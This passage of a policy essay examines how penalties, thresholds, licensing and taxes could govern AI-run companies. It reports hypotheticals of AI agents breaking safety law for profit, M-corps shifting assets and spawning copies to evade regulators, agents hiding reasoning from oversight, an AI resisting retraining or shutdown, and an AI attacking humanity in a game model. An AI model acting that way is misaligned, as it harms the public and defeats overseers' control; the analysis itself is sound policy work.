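| Memberless LLC, if courts allowed it | Software | Nobody | The company | A court |
| Blockchain-governed LLC | Programs and token holders' votes | Its members | The company | Its members or a court |
| Delaware AIC (draft) | An AI agent | One member | The company, and the member in some cases | The member, the Secretary of State or a court |
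| Argentine automated company (as announced in August 2026) | Software, under supervision | Its shareholders | The company and a responsible person or company, on terms not yet settled | Presumably its owners or a court |
| Ordinary LLC whose manager follows an AI agent | The manager on paper, the agent in practice | Its members | The company, and the manager if personally at fault | Its members or a court |

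## Whether penalties can restrain an AI-run company

The law restrains an ordinary company by threatening both the company and the people who run it. A company that breaks the law may have to pay a fine and compensate the people it harmed. A regulator can withdraw the licence that a bank or an airline needs to operate, and a court can dissolve a company. Courts can also ban individuals from running companies or send them to prison. After Volkswagen cheated in American emissions tests, it agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and two of its employees received prison sentences.

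An AI-run company can lose its money, its licence or its registration, but nobody can imprison the AI that manages it. Blycha and colleagues argue that corporate responsibility has always depended on identifiable humans, such as officers who can be personally liable, and that an AI system has no body or feelings that punishment could affect. How much this matters depends on how well the other penalties work on their own.

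### When breaking the law pays

Suppose Ben owns a company that an AI agent manages, and the agent can earn $2 million by selling heaters without a compulsory safety test. The breach pays when

G > p × min(F, A)

Here G is the gain, p is the chance that a regulator catches the company, F is the fine, and A is the company's assets. The formula uses the smaller of F and A because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. The formula builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime as a choice that depends on the expected punishment.

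If a breach earns $2 million and carries a 25% chance of a $12 million fine, the expected fine is $3 million, so a company that can pay it would lose money on average. A company with only $1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $250,000 and it gains $1.75 million on average. It would need at least $8 million at stake to be deterred. Raising the fine to $100 million would make no difference to this company, and even certain detection would not be enough, because it would lose $1 million to gain $2 million.

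These figures apply if Ben has already taken the $2 million out as a dividend. If the money is still in the company's account, a court can take $3 million, which raises the expected cost to $750,000.

Withdrawing a licence or dissolving a company works differently because it takes away future profits. If closure would cost Ben another $10 million in profits, a 25% chance of it adds $2.5 million to the expected cost, which is enough to deter even a company with little cash. This protects the public well from an established business with trained staff and loyal customers, but much less from a company whose owner can register a new one and restart the same software the next day.

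In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages or fines a court may order. They therefore have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a $60,000 test would cut the chance of a $2 million injury from 10% to 2%. A company that must pay for every injury, and has the money to do so, saves an average of $160,000 by testing (8% of $2 million). A company with $500,000 can lose no more than that, so testing saves it only $40,000 on average and it skips the test. It would need at least $750,000 in assets for the test to cover its cost.

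The asset threshold is lower if the company is liable only when careless. Testing then removes its whole 10% risk of having to pay, so $600,000 in assets is enough to make testing worthwhile. Shavell also noted that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy insurance, since much of the cover would protect their victims rather than themselves.

Giving the AI its own legal personality does not solve this problem. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), though, the practical aim of one such proposal for robots was to give victims someone to hold liable when nobody could trace the harm to a human's fault.

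The formula also assumes that whoever runs the company responds to expected costs. An agent might not, since the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they preferred. *How to Count AIs* relies on selection as well as incentives, and selection may help penalties work in this case. If fines make an agent unprofitable, its owner will replace it, even if the agent doesn't care about them. But when breaches are profitable, selection favours the agents that commit them.

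### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that legal personhood for AI would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology. Part of their argument concerns companies that software runs, which they call machine corporations or M-corps. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes their main scenario:

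1. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union.
2. A regulator takes action against one of them.
3. The group immediately files court challenges and moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies.
4. It creates new companies to hold those assets.

Computer security has a similar problem, the Sybil attack, in which one person operates many false identities, although the identities here are real companies that can sue.

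The scenario mainly reduces A in the deterrence formula, the amount of money a fine can take. If a group has $10 million spread evenly over 50 companies, a fine on one company can take at most $200,000. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost is $50,000. If the company moves three quarters of its money away before the judgment, the expected cost falls to $12,500.

Business owners split their assets among companies to limit liability long before AI. In a New York case from 1966, a pedestrian injured by a taxi found that its owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged. Courts can reverse transfers that a company makes to avoid its creditors, and sometimes treat sister companies as one. But each attempt takes a lawsuit, and software could set up another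 company before a lawyer had prepared the case. *Human Indignity* (2018) warned that a superintelligent AI in charge of a corporation could find loopholes in the law and flood the courts with frivolous cases.

An M-corp usually has a human owner, who can go to prison for telling the agent to commit fraud. Hoel and Aguirre's point about prison therefore applies to owners who ask only for profit and avoid learning how the agent earns it. Human-run companies have a version of this problem, because prosecutors often cannot prove what senior managers knew. But a human manager who considers skipping the safety test has to weigh even a small chance of prison, and Ben's agent does not. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps look especially well suited to antisocial and underhanded work.

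They also expect trouble with evidence. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in logs of its agents' reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. The volume is probably the smaller problem, since using a model to search ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 at $1 per million tokens. Employees seldom write down their reasons for breaking the law, so prosecutors could get more evidence from the logs than they usually have. The logs would be much less useful if agents reasoned in a form that people cannot read, which Markovic says some developers are moving towards.

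Hoel and Aguirre propose several remedies:

- Every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction would need at least one named person who really controls it and answers for its conduct.
- A national registry would tie each AI agent to a human supervisor.
- The law would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, would update them so that banks could turn M-corps away.

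They leave open how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, and how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that an AI running a company would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. This could also weaken penalties, because a group of profitable M-corps could fund campaigns against its regulators.

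### Giving an AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein consider AGI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. They assume it is powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not to be sure of succeeding.

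Some argue that, under present law, fines and other penalties could not deter an AI that runs a company. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to do so if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that expects this has nothing more to lose. It is completely judgment-proof because it has no assets of its own, however much money it has earned for its owner.

Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game between AI and humanity. An attack by humans means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an attack by the AI means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The numbers are each side's payoffs.

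| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If the humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same holds for the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

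Forbidding people to delete an AI could help, but only with some payoffs. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make obedience as good for it as fighting. That would leave humans with at most 2,999, so they would prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then do better by attacking. The AI may also doubt that people will keep a promise that costs them money.

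Contracts differ because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. In the model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, the most it could have gained by attacking. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns and the right to sue if somebody destroys it or its belongings.

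An AI with property would also have something for a court to take away, so Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a precondition for imposing enforceable duties on AGI. Their argument bears on the deterrence formula because an AI that owned $8 million and expected to keep it could respond to the $12 million fine in the heater example.

### How far the trading argument holds

Peace is not certain in the model even when trade is worth more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as dominant, meaning it would be best whatever the other side does. But in their final table, an AI that is attacked gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Mutual attack therefore remains possible, and peace depends on trust. If future trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, the limit rises to five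 in six.

In the model, a trade years from now is also worth as much as one today. If later trades are worth less, adding more of them can make up the difference only when the discount per trade is very small, although Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean that more trades are needed. Let δ be today's value of 1 unit from the next trade. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so no number of trades is enough if δ is lower.

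The risk that people will take the rights away has the same effect. Suppose an AI trades once a day and thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that people will repeal its rights and shut it down. Its future trade is worth about 10,400, so it keeps trading. If it puts the chance at one in three, the value falls to about 2,700, and it does better by striking first. Trading a hundred times a day would multiply both figures by a hundred and make peace the better choice again. So the argument works best for an AI that trades a lot and a government that people expect to keep its word.

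Evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The people in these studies also could not copy themselves or expect to become far stronger than their neighbours.

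Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better by paying an accountant $300. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to control a robot. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this fails if the AI is short of energy, which people need too.

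Critics object that AI workers, unlike lawyers, can be copied on demand. If an AI can do the maintenance with another hour of chip time that costs $1, no AI will pay a person more than $1 to do it. Wages stay high only while chips are scarce, and AI systems could help build more of them. Defenders reply that such an economy might be so rich that even a small human share would be large. That may be true, but in this model an AI that no longer gains from trading with people has no reason to leave them their share.

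Other critics worry that an AI with rights over itself could refuse retraining, which is how developers now correct bad behaviour, or trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win a conflict with people. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights and could protect the AI industry from legal accountability.

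Some rights would be compatible with switching an AI off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could let people suspend even an AI with a right to continued existence, if they stored its weights and state so that it could resume. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The law professor Wulf Kaal argues, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), that an agent with a good reputation to protect may prefer a temporary pause to resisting and losing its record. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it.

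Property rights can also be too strong for penalties to work. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. A court could not seize these to collect a fine, so an AI whose wealth was mostly computing power would be nearly as judgment-proof as one that owned nothing.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would change little for Ben's company today, because the company can already own property and sue, and nobody has shown that its agent values money for its own sake. The company's owner does value it that way, so most practical remedies act on owners or on other people with something to lose.

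### Putting enough at stake

The table applies several remedies to the heater example, in which the gain is $2 million, the fine is $12 million, the chance of detection is 25% and the company holds $1 million.

| Change | Expected cost | Does the breach still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | Yes |
| Regulators catch three breaches in four | $750,000 | Yes |
| A bank holds a further $10 million as a bond | $2.75 million | No |
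| An owner with $20 million is liable for the whole fine | $3 million | No |
| The company pays a stand-in $100,000 to take the blame | $350,000 | Yes |

A minimum capital requirement deters breaches only if it is large compared with what the company could gain from them. At a 25% chance of detection, a $100,000 requirement deters breaches worth up to $25,000. An $8 million requirement would deter the heater breach but would keep out almost every small business. A sensible rule would raise the amount with the company's sales and the harm it could do. A bank or court should hold the money, because an agent that can spend the company's capital can move it to a sister company. Delaware's draft does not yet give a figure.

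Compulsory insurance is better suited to accidents. An insurer that can verify the $60,000 heater test can charge $40,000 to cover a $2 million injury if the company tests, and $200,000 if it does not. Testing then saves the company $160,000 in premiums, the same amount it would save in expected damages if it could pay for the injury itself. If the insurer cannot tell whether a company has tested, it has to charge the same price either way, and the incentive to test disappears.

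Insurers may also struggle to cover companies whose agents share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay much more. If one fault in the model causes all the claims, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Insurance is a poor remedy for deliberate breaches, because a policy that paid the fine would remove the reason to obey the law. Insurers usually refuse to sell such cover, and courts usually refuse to enforce it.

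Making owners liable for what the company cannot pay gives them a direct reason to choose a safer agent. It also removes most of the benefit of limited liability, and investors with small stakes would not buy shares on those terms. A better rule for companies with many shareholders would hold liable only those who control the business or took money out before the judgment. Even then, the owner on paper may be another company with no assets, so courts have to trace the chain of ownership to a person or business that can pay.

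Developers usually have more money than their customers. Suppose one in 1,000 companies using a developer's agents commits a breach like the heater example each year, regulators catch a quarter of them, and the developer has to pay the $11 million that each company caught cannot pay. That would cost the developer an average of $2,750 per customer per year. The developer could add this to its price or spend money on making the agents less likely to break the law. But careful customers would pay for careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart, and a developer that had published its model's weights would have no customers to charge. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal to put more liability on developers of opaque agents is more targeted, since developers choose how readable their agents' reasoning is.

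### A person who can really say no

Requiring a responsible human brings back the threat of prison, which works even if the company has no money. But a company can hire someone to take the risk. A stand-in who considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $400,000 will accept a 25% chance of one for anything above $100,000. For Ben's company, that raises the expected cost of the breach from $250,000 to about $350,000, still far below the $2 million it gains. The stand-in would deter the company only by demanding more than $1.75 million, which means considering prison as bad as losing $7 million, and companies will look for people who ask for much less.

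For decades, people have served as official directors of companies that others run. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants, held an estimated 15,000 directorships, mostly of this kind. British law partly deals with this by imposing many of a director's duties on a "shadow director", someone whose instructions the official directors usually follow. This works when a human gives the instructions, but if an AI agent gives them, courts have to look for whoever chose the agent, set its goals or takes the profits.

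Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of real control therefore matters more than the requirement to name somebody. A regulator could test for control by asking whether the named person can stop the agent, freeze payments and read the records, and by holding surprise drills to see whether they do. The law could also punish whoever hires a stand-in, so that the real owner cannot pay someone else to take the risk.

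Limiting how many companies one person may answer for would also make copying expensive. With a limit of five, a group that wanted 1,000 companies would need to pay 200 responsible people, each of whom could become a witness against the others. Creating a new company would again take at least as long as finding someone willing to risk prison for it.

Penalties can't restrain an AI-run company registered abroad unless a government can reach something the company needs. Banks are the obvious place to start, because they can freeze money before the company moves it and refuse accounts to companies with no accountable person. A company that cannot pay for computing soon stops running, even if no court has dissolved it. A company that holds cryptocurrency could avoid the banks, so businesses that rent out computing power would have to check their customers too.

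## Rules that depend on the size of a business

A penalty can restrain a company only if the company has a legal duty, and many duties apply only to businesses whose staff, sales or assets exceed a threshold. Lawmakers exempt small businesses because these businesses usually do less harm and are less able to afford the paperwork. The number of employees used to be a reasonable guide to both harm and ability to pay, since a business usually had to hire more people to produce more.

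Suppose Ana and Ben's bureau has grown into a company with five people and 50,000 agents. It sells €400 million of translations a year in the European Union but has only €40 million in assets, because it rents the agents and the computers they run on.

| Rule | Threshold | Does the bureau reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| American law on notice of mass layoffs | 100 employees | No |
| EU definition of a large business | 250 staff, or more than €50 million in sales and €43 million in assets | No |
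| EU merger notification (main test) | Combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for at least two of the companies | Yes, if a large enough company buys it |
| Stricter American rules that apply automatically to large banks | $250 billion in assets | No |

The layoff law gives workers 60 days to look for another job. Agents don't need that time, so it makes sense for this law to count only people.

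The EU definition is more of a problem. A business counts as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either its sales or its assets are below the limit. The bureau meets the staff and asset limits, so it qualifies despite its €400 million in sales. Many EU laws treat such businesses more leniently. If the bureau used AI in a way that the EU AI Act bans, its maximum fine would be €28 million (7% of sales), while a large business with the same sales could be fined €35 million. EU accounting rules work better. They class a company as large if it exceeds two of three limits (250 staff, €50 million in sales and €25 million in assets), and the bureau exceeds those for sales and assets.

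The merger rule does not count staff, but it does depend on prices. A second test covers some smaller deals, but only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €100 million. If competition cut the bureau's prices by four fifths and it translated as many manuals as before, its sales would fall to €80 million and a buyer would no longer have to notify the European Commission. The main American test is whether the value of the deal exceeds a threshold, currently a little over $130 million, so it can cover a company with low sales if the buyer pays a high price.

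The bank rule would miss a company whose agents approved loans at every large bank, because the loans would be on the banks' books. When international regulators identify the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, they also consider how closely a bank is connected to others and how hard it would be to replace. Those criteria suit suppliers of agents much better than a count of staff or assets.

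Counting agents as employees would not fix these rules. The bureau might run 50,000 agents at noon and 500 at midnight, or get the same work from half as many agents running twice as fast. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on spending on computing, which is harder to disguise because the supplier has invoices for it, but they would have to adjust the threshold as computing got cheaper.

### Models, uses and organisations

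Laws written for AI can apply to models with certain technical properties, uses such as hiring, or the organisations that develop the models, without relying on staff numbers.

Most rules for AI models rely on the amount of computing used in training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this amount is fairly easy to measure and tracks a model's abilities, and that rules based on it automatically exempt smaller developers. But Caputo (2025) warns that such rules become less effective if developers no longer improve models mainly through larger training runs.

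That had already begun to happen, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at programming because it spent more time reasoning before it answered. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. The threshold is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Several hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one, even if none of them reached the threshold.

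Rules for particular uses of AI can burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Rules for uses also come too late if a model learned during training to deceive people, since its users can seldom detect the deception.

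Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that regulating how people use AI within one country is broadly feasible, but that governments will struggle to verify what developers around the world are building.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the main rules to cover large developers as organisations. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some risks also have little to do with any particular model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire somebody who sabotages its security.

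One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good solution to another objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. The spending threshold will also need updating, since Anthropic alone spent nearly ten times that amount on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

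### A large company that trains nothing

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", regardless of its developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, based partly on how many business users they have. It can fine developers from August 2026.

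According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, three states have passed laws on safety plans for the most advanced AI. The federal government has been considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, according to Lawfare.

None of these rules applies to the bureau. It trains no models, so it is not a developer under California's law, and none of its spending counts towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The AI Act gives deployers duties in areas it considers high-risk, such as hiring and lending, but translating manuals is not one of those areas, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

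Consumer law and product liability still apply to the bureau, so the gap matters less than it first appears. But nobody is required to test how the bureau's 50,000 agents behave together. The developer tests the model, usually without the bureau's tools and instructions. Experiments by Shen and colleagues show that a group of agents can behave worse than a single agent.

Lawmakers could close the gap with a second threshold based on how much a business spends on running agents. If the bureau paid €150 million a year for its agents, a threshold of €100 million would include it. Many banks and retailers would also qualify, so the duties should be fairly light, such as testing the whole group of agents, reporting serious incidents and showing that somebody can stop them.

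### Licences for agents and access for regulators

Electricians need a licence even if they work alone, and Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing agents in a similar way. An agent might need particular training before it could work in law or finance, or manage critical infrastructure. It might also have to trade on approved platforms, where regulators could monitor it. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether governments or private bodies should issue licences, and whether some agents are too dangerous to license.

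Licensing should be easier for agents than for people in one respect, since a single exam could cover 50,000 identical copies. But an agent can change more abruptly than a lawyer after passing, because the developer may replace the model or the bureau may rewrite its instructions within a month. Frequent exams would favour large developers. If each exam cost €200,000, a developer with five new versions a year and agents in ten occupations would pay €10 million annually.

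Regulators also need to understand what they are licensing. They can crash-test a car without seeing the manufacturer's files, but Hadfield and Koh argue that a proper assessment of the most advanced AI requires the training data and methods as well as the finished product. Universities and governments cannot afford to reproduce these models, and smaller public models behave differently. Hadfield and Koh therefore want to reconsider how far trade secret law should let developers withhold their training data and methods.

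Tax inspectors and competition authorities already see confidential files, but the law sets out what a company must do, and that determines what officials may ask for. With AI, governments need the information to decide whether to have rules at all. That is a good argument for access, but developers invest in research partly because they can keep the results secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a stolen algorithm, and one could be stolen from a regulator's computers too, so inspections at the developer's own offices would be safer than sending copies to the government. Inspections would work best without warning, since banks tend to game their stress tests, as Hadfield and Koh point out.

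### The same mistake in many companies

A danger can be large even if every company involved is small. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an afternoon. It began when investors were already nervous and an investment company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to a share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

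About $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes, and Hadfield and Koh say trading programs probably made the fall worse. They cite research finding that automated traders could bear less risk than traditional ones and so could not absorb such heavy selling.

The programs in the flash crash came from different companies and reacted in similar ways to the same prices. Copies of one model would be more alike. Suppose 1,000 heater companies each use an agent to forecast winter demand, and a typical forecast is wrong by s = 10%. The typical error in the average forecast is

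s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Here N is the number of companies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average forecast is typically off by only 0.3%, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low. The typical error rises to 3.2% at a correlation of 0.1 and to 7.1% at 0.5, where the whole country may run short of heaters.

No threshold based on the size of individual companies would reveal that many of them relied on the same model. A regulator would need to know how many did, and could then ask the most important companies to keep a second model ready.

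The problem grows when one supplier serves many industries. Competition authorities usually examine one market at a time. A supplier that ran 40% of the agents in each of translation, insurance and tax advice might have strong rivals in every market, yet one fault could interrupt 40% of the agents in all three. Hadfield and Koh note that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers. The risk of a shared failure remains even if the supplier charges a fair price.

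Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank. An attacker who hid instructions in web pages, for example, might mislead agents in thousands of businesses at once. Since 2025, European financial supervisors have directly overseen certain technology suppliers because so many banks depend on them, which partly addresses this kind of risk.

### A partly separate market for agents

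In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe markets in which agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy". They classify these markets by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and goods move between them and the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate design, a large agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could quickly affect people.

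Under this separation, Ana could pay €5,000 into the agent market, and the operator would give her agent credits that only agents can spend. Her agent would use them to buy proofreading from another company's agent. To convert the credits to euros, that company would go through the operator, which would check who owns the agent and limit the withdrawal. If 1,000 companies use the same model and each can withdraw at most €10,000 an hour, a fault in that model can take no more than €10 million out of the market in the first hour. The operator could also stop all withdrawals, much as the exchange stopped trading in 2010.

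Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents equal budgets to bid for scarce resources, so that the person with the most capable agent or the most money doesn't always win. This would work for sharing computing time at a university, but it is less clear why a business would accept the same budget as a rival a tenth of its size.

The limits at the gate involve a similar trade-off. A low limit protects outsiders but makes the market useless to anyone who needs to buy a lorryload of heaters today. Companies would then trade outside it unless the law stopped them. The design therefore looks most practical for markets in purely digital goods, such as data and computing time, and for testing new kinds of agents.

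### Taxing production without a payroll

A more immediate reason for governments to care how many people a business employs is tax revenue. In 2024, 84% of American federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes (which employers and workers pay on wages) (Price and Suresh, 2026, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*). Some of the income tax falls on investment income, so the share from taxes on labour is closer to three quarters.

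The bureau in its early days, with eight employees, shows what happens when wages disappear. The table uses assumed tax rates of 35% on wages and 21% on profit, and counts the profits from the earlier example as taxable.

| | Eight employees | AI agents, old prices | AI agents, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | €210,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Tax on profit | €18,900 | €132,300 | €6,300 |
| Total | €228,900 | €132,300 | €6,300 |

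The last figure exaggerates the loss. Customers now pay €600,000 less, and if the pump manufacturer and the others keep the savings as profit, they owe another €126,000 in tax. If competition makes them cut their own prices, the government loses that tax too. Price and Suresh find both effects at the national level. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour, and very cheap AI could reduce profits and prices so much that even higher rates would raise little.

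Other economists expect revenue to rise, because AI will also make the economy grow. The Yale Budget Lab projects that rapid AI progress would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, and about twice as much if labour kept its present share of income (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) covers the next 30 years. In its most extreme scenario, all the gains go to owners of capital, and federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise have been. If workers shared the gains, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because they depend on Congress letting much of its spending lag behind economic growth.

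ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, sees no reason to change the tax base yet because it expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. The disagreement is mainly about whether they will. If the bureau's eight translators soon earn as much elsewhere, the government gets its €210,000 back.

### What to tax instead

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that the paper suggested relying more on capital for tax revenue, through higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and exploring "taxes related to automated labor". It also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and doesn't include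 tax rates.

There is room to raise taxes on capital. The top American rate is 20% on capital gains and 37% on labour income, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the effective tax rate is about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Michel disputes their method in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and warns that very high taxes would drive AI investment abroad.

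Most economists distinguish two kinds of return on capital. The normal return is the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile, and taxing it discourages investment. Any return above that is a rent, such as the extra profit of a developer with no close rival. A government can tax rents without discouraging investment, but rents are hard to tell apart from rewards for taking a big risk.

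Other proposals tax AI more directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises Falk and Tsoukalas's argument for a tax on automation. In the earlier example of ten companies, the one that automates saves €80 and loses €6.30 in sales, but ignores the €56.70 that the other nine lose. A tax of €56.70 would make it take their losses into account. It would still automate, because it would gain €17 after the tax, but a company that saved only €50 would not.

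Such a tax requires officials to decide which layoffs AI caused. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) point out that officials in an American programme for workers displaced by trade have long struggled to decide which layoffs trade caused. A company that used agents from the start would owe nothing, because it never had anyone to lay off.

A token tax avoids that problem by taxing the text a model produces. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such a tax is easy to audit and does little harm to innovation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that providers can redefine a token. If a provider made its tokens twice as long, the same text would take half as many tokens and the tax would halve. A tax on the provider's revenue would be harder to avoid.

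Bunn and Muresiano, who work for the Tax Foundation, oppose special taxes on tokens or computing, arguing that such taxes penalise people for adopting a new technology. They add that existing taxes already apply to AI. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centres paid so much property tax.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, accept token taxes only on services sold to consumers. If businesses paid too, the pump manufacturer would pay tax on its own agents and, through the bureau's prices, on the bureau's agents. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. As wages shrink, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which can reach people who live on dividends as well as workers. The poor spend a larger share of their income than the rich, so these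 taxes would need to be progressive or pay for generous benefits.

Even consumption taxes would fail if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats this as a harvesting problem, in which people decide how much of a growing stock to take each year. In its simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

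Suppose an AI-run company has €100 billion of capital that grows by 10% a year before tax. A 4% tax on that capital raises €4 billion in the first year and lets the capital keep growing by about 6% a year. An 8% tax raises €8 billion in the first year but cuts growth to about 2%, so after about 18 years the lower tax brings in more each year. This works only if the government can still measure the company's capital and collect the tax, which could be difficult because the company might by then own most of the computers the tax office uses.
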